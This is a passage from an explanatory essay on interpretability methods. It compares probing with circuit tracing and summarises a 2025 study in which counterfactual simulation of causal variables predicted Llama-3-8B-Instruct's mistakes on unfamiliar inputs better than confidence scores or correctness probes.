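Starting with probes would have been less helpful here. The heads' output contains both the repeated name and its position, so probes might well have decoded both. Researchers would still have needed an intervention to learn which mattered more. But a researcher who stopped after finding the heads would not have known what information the heads pass on. The position variable has since proved useful in a different model from the one where Wang and colleagues found it.

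### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

If an explanation identifies how a model gets answers right, it should help predict when the model will get them wrong. Defenders of causal abstraction rely on this kind of generalisation to rule out contrived explanations. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model.

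Huang and colleagues used five tasks. Two were indirect object identification, with the position variable, and deciding whether a price fell within a given range. The other three were factual recall (RAVEL), answering multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU) and following an instruction (UnlearnHP). Researchers knew less about how models perform these three. For each task, the team made two kinds of unfamiliar input, for example by translating the prompts, adding typing errors or replacing the dollar sign with the Turkish lira sign.

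The aim was to predict whether each of the model's answers was correct. They compared these methods:

- **Confidence** uses the probability that the model assigns to its own answer.
- **A correctness probe** learns to separate right answers from wrong ones, using activations at a chosen place, such as the last word of the prompt.
- **Value probing** first locates a variable by interchange interventions, then trains a linear probe to read its value. If the probe is unsure of the value, the method predicts a wrong answer.
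- **Counterfactual simulation** copies the variable from the new input into several inputs that the model has already answered correctly. If the model then gives the answers that the algorithm predicts, the method predicts that its answer to the new input is right.

For the mango sentence, counterfactual simulation would transfer the position of the repeated name into other sentences and check whether the model chose the person in the corresponding place. This tests whether the rest of the model responds properly to the variable, while value probing tests only whether the variable can be read clearly.

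The score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows one kind of unfamiliar input for each task.

| Task and change | Confidence (best version) | Correctness probe at the last word | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
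| Indirect object, new language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, new language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten tests on unfamiliar inputs and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was less consistent on familiar inputs. On the price task, for example, a correctness probe at the last word scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. But the probe's score fell to 0.627 when the currency changed, so the probe had probably learned signs of success that were specific to the original prompts.

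On the indirect object task, value probing and counterfactual simulation used the same position variable, but when the language changed, value probing scored 0.611 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.997. Locating the variable did not help much until the researchers also tested how the model responded to it. Part of the difference may be that counterfactual simulation has more information, since it runs the model several times and examines its answers, while value probing uses only a single reading.

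A fairer test of the variables themselves trains the same kind of correctness probe on activations that carry a confirmed variable and on the remaining activations at the same place. On unfamiliar inputs, probes on the confirmed variables scored higher in seven of the ten tests. For indirect objects in a new language, they scored 0.806, compared with 0.541 for probes on the other activations. When the sentences were reworded instead, probes on the other activations scored higher, at 0.749 compared with 0.665. Confirming a variable by intervention is therefore a good but fallible guide to which activations will remain informative.

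Huang and colleagues also found that variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally gave better predictions, until the accuracy approached 100%. Some variables in early layers passed the swap test but were poor predictors, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. So an explanation meant to predict mistakes has to include the steps where they occur.

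### Does the order matter?

The order seems to matter less than whether researchers can guess which variable to look for. In Othello, the board was an obvious guess, and accurate probes gave later researchers the variables they needed to describe neurons. The position signal in GPT-2 small and the planned rhyme were less obvious, and methods that didn't require naming them in advance worked well. Even in Othello, the obvious labels were slightly wrong, and the circuit was much easier to trace once researchers corrected them.

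There is better evidence for combining the two kinds of result. Huang and colleagues showed that a variable confirmed by intervention usually predicts behaviour on unfamiliar inputs better than activations chosen without that evidence, and that testing the model's response to the variable often improves the predictions much further. But they took their variables from earlier research and didn't test a predictor based on a circuit alone, such as whether the usual heads were active. Their results therefore favour the combination over probing alone, but don't show whether the combination would beat circuit analysis alone.

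None of these studies compared probing first with tracing circuits first on the same problem. To compare them directly, organisers would give several teams the same amount of time and computing power and the same networks, whose algorithms only the organisers would know. Some teams would begin with probes and others with circuits, while control groups would use only one method. Each team would then predict what mistakes the networks would make on new kinds of input and how they would respond to new interventions. The networks should include some whose variables are easy to guess and some whose variables are not, since the best order may well differ between them.
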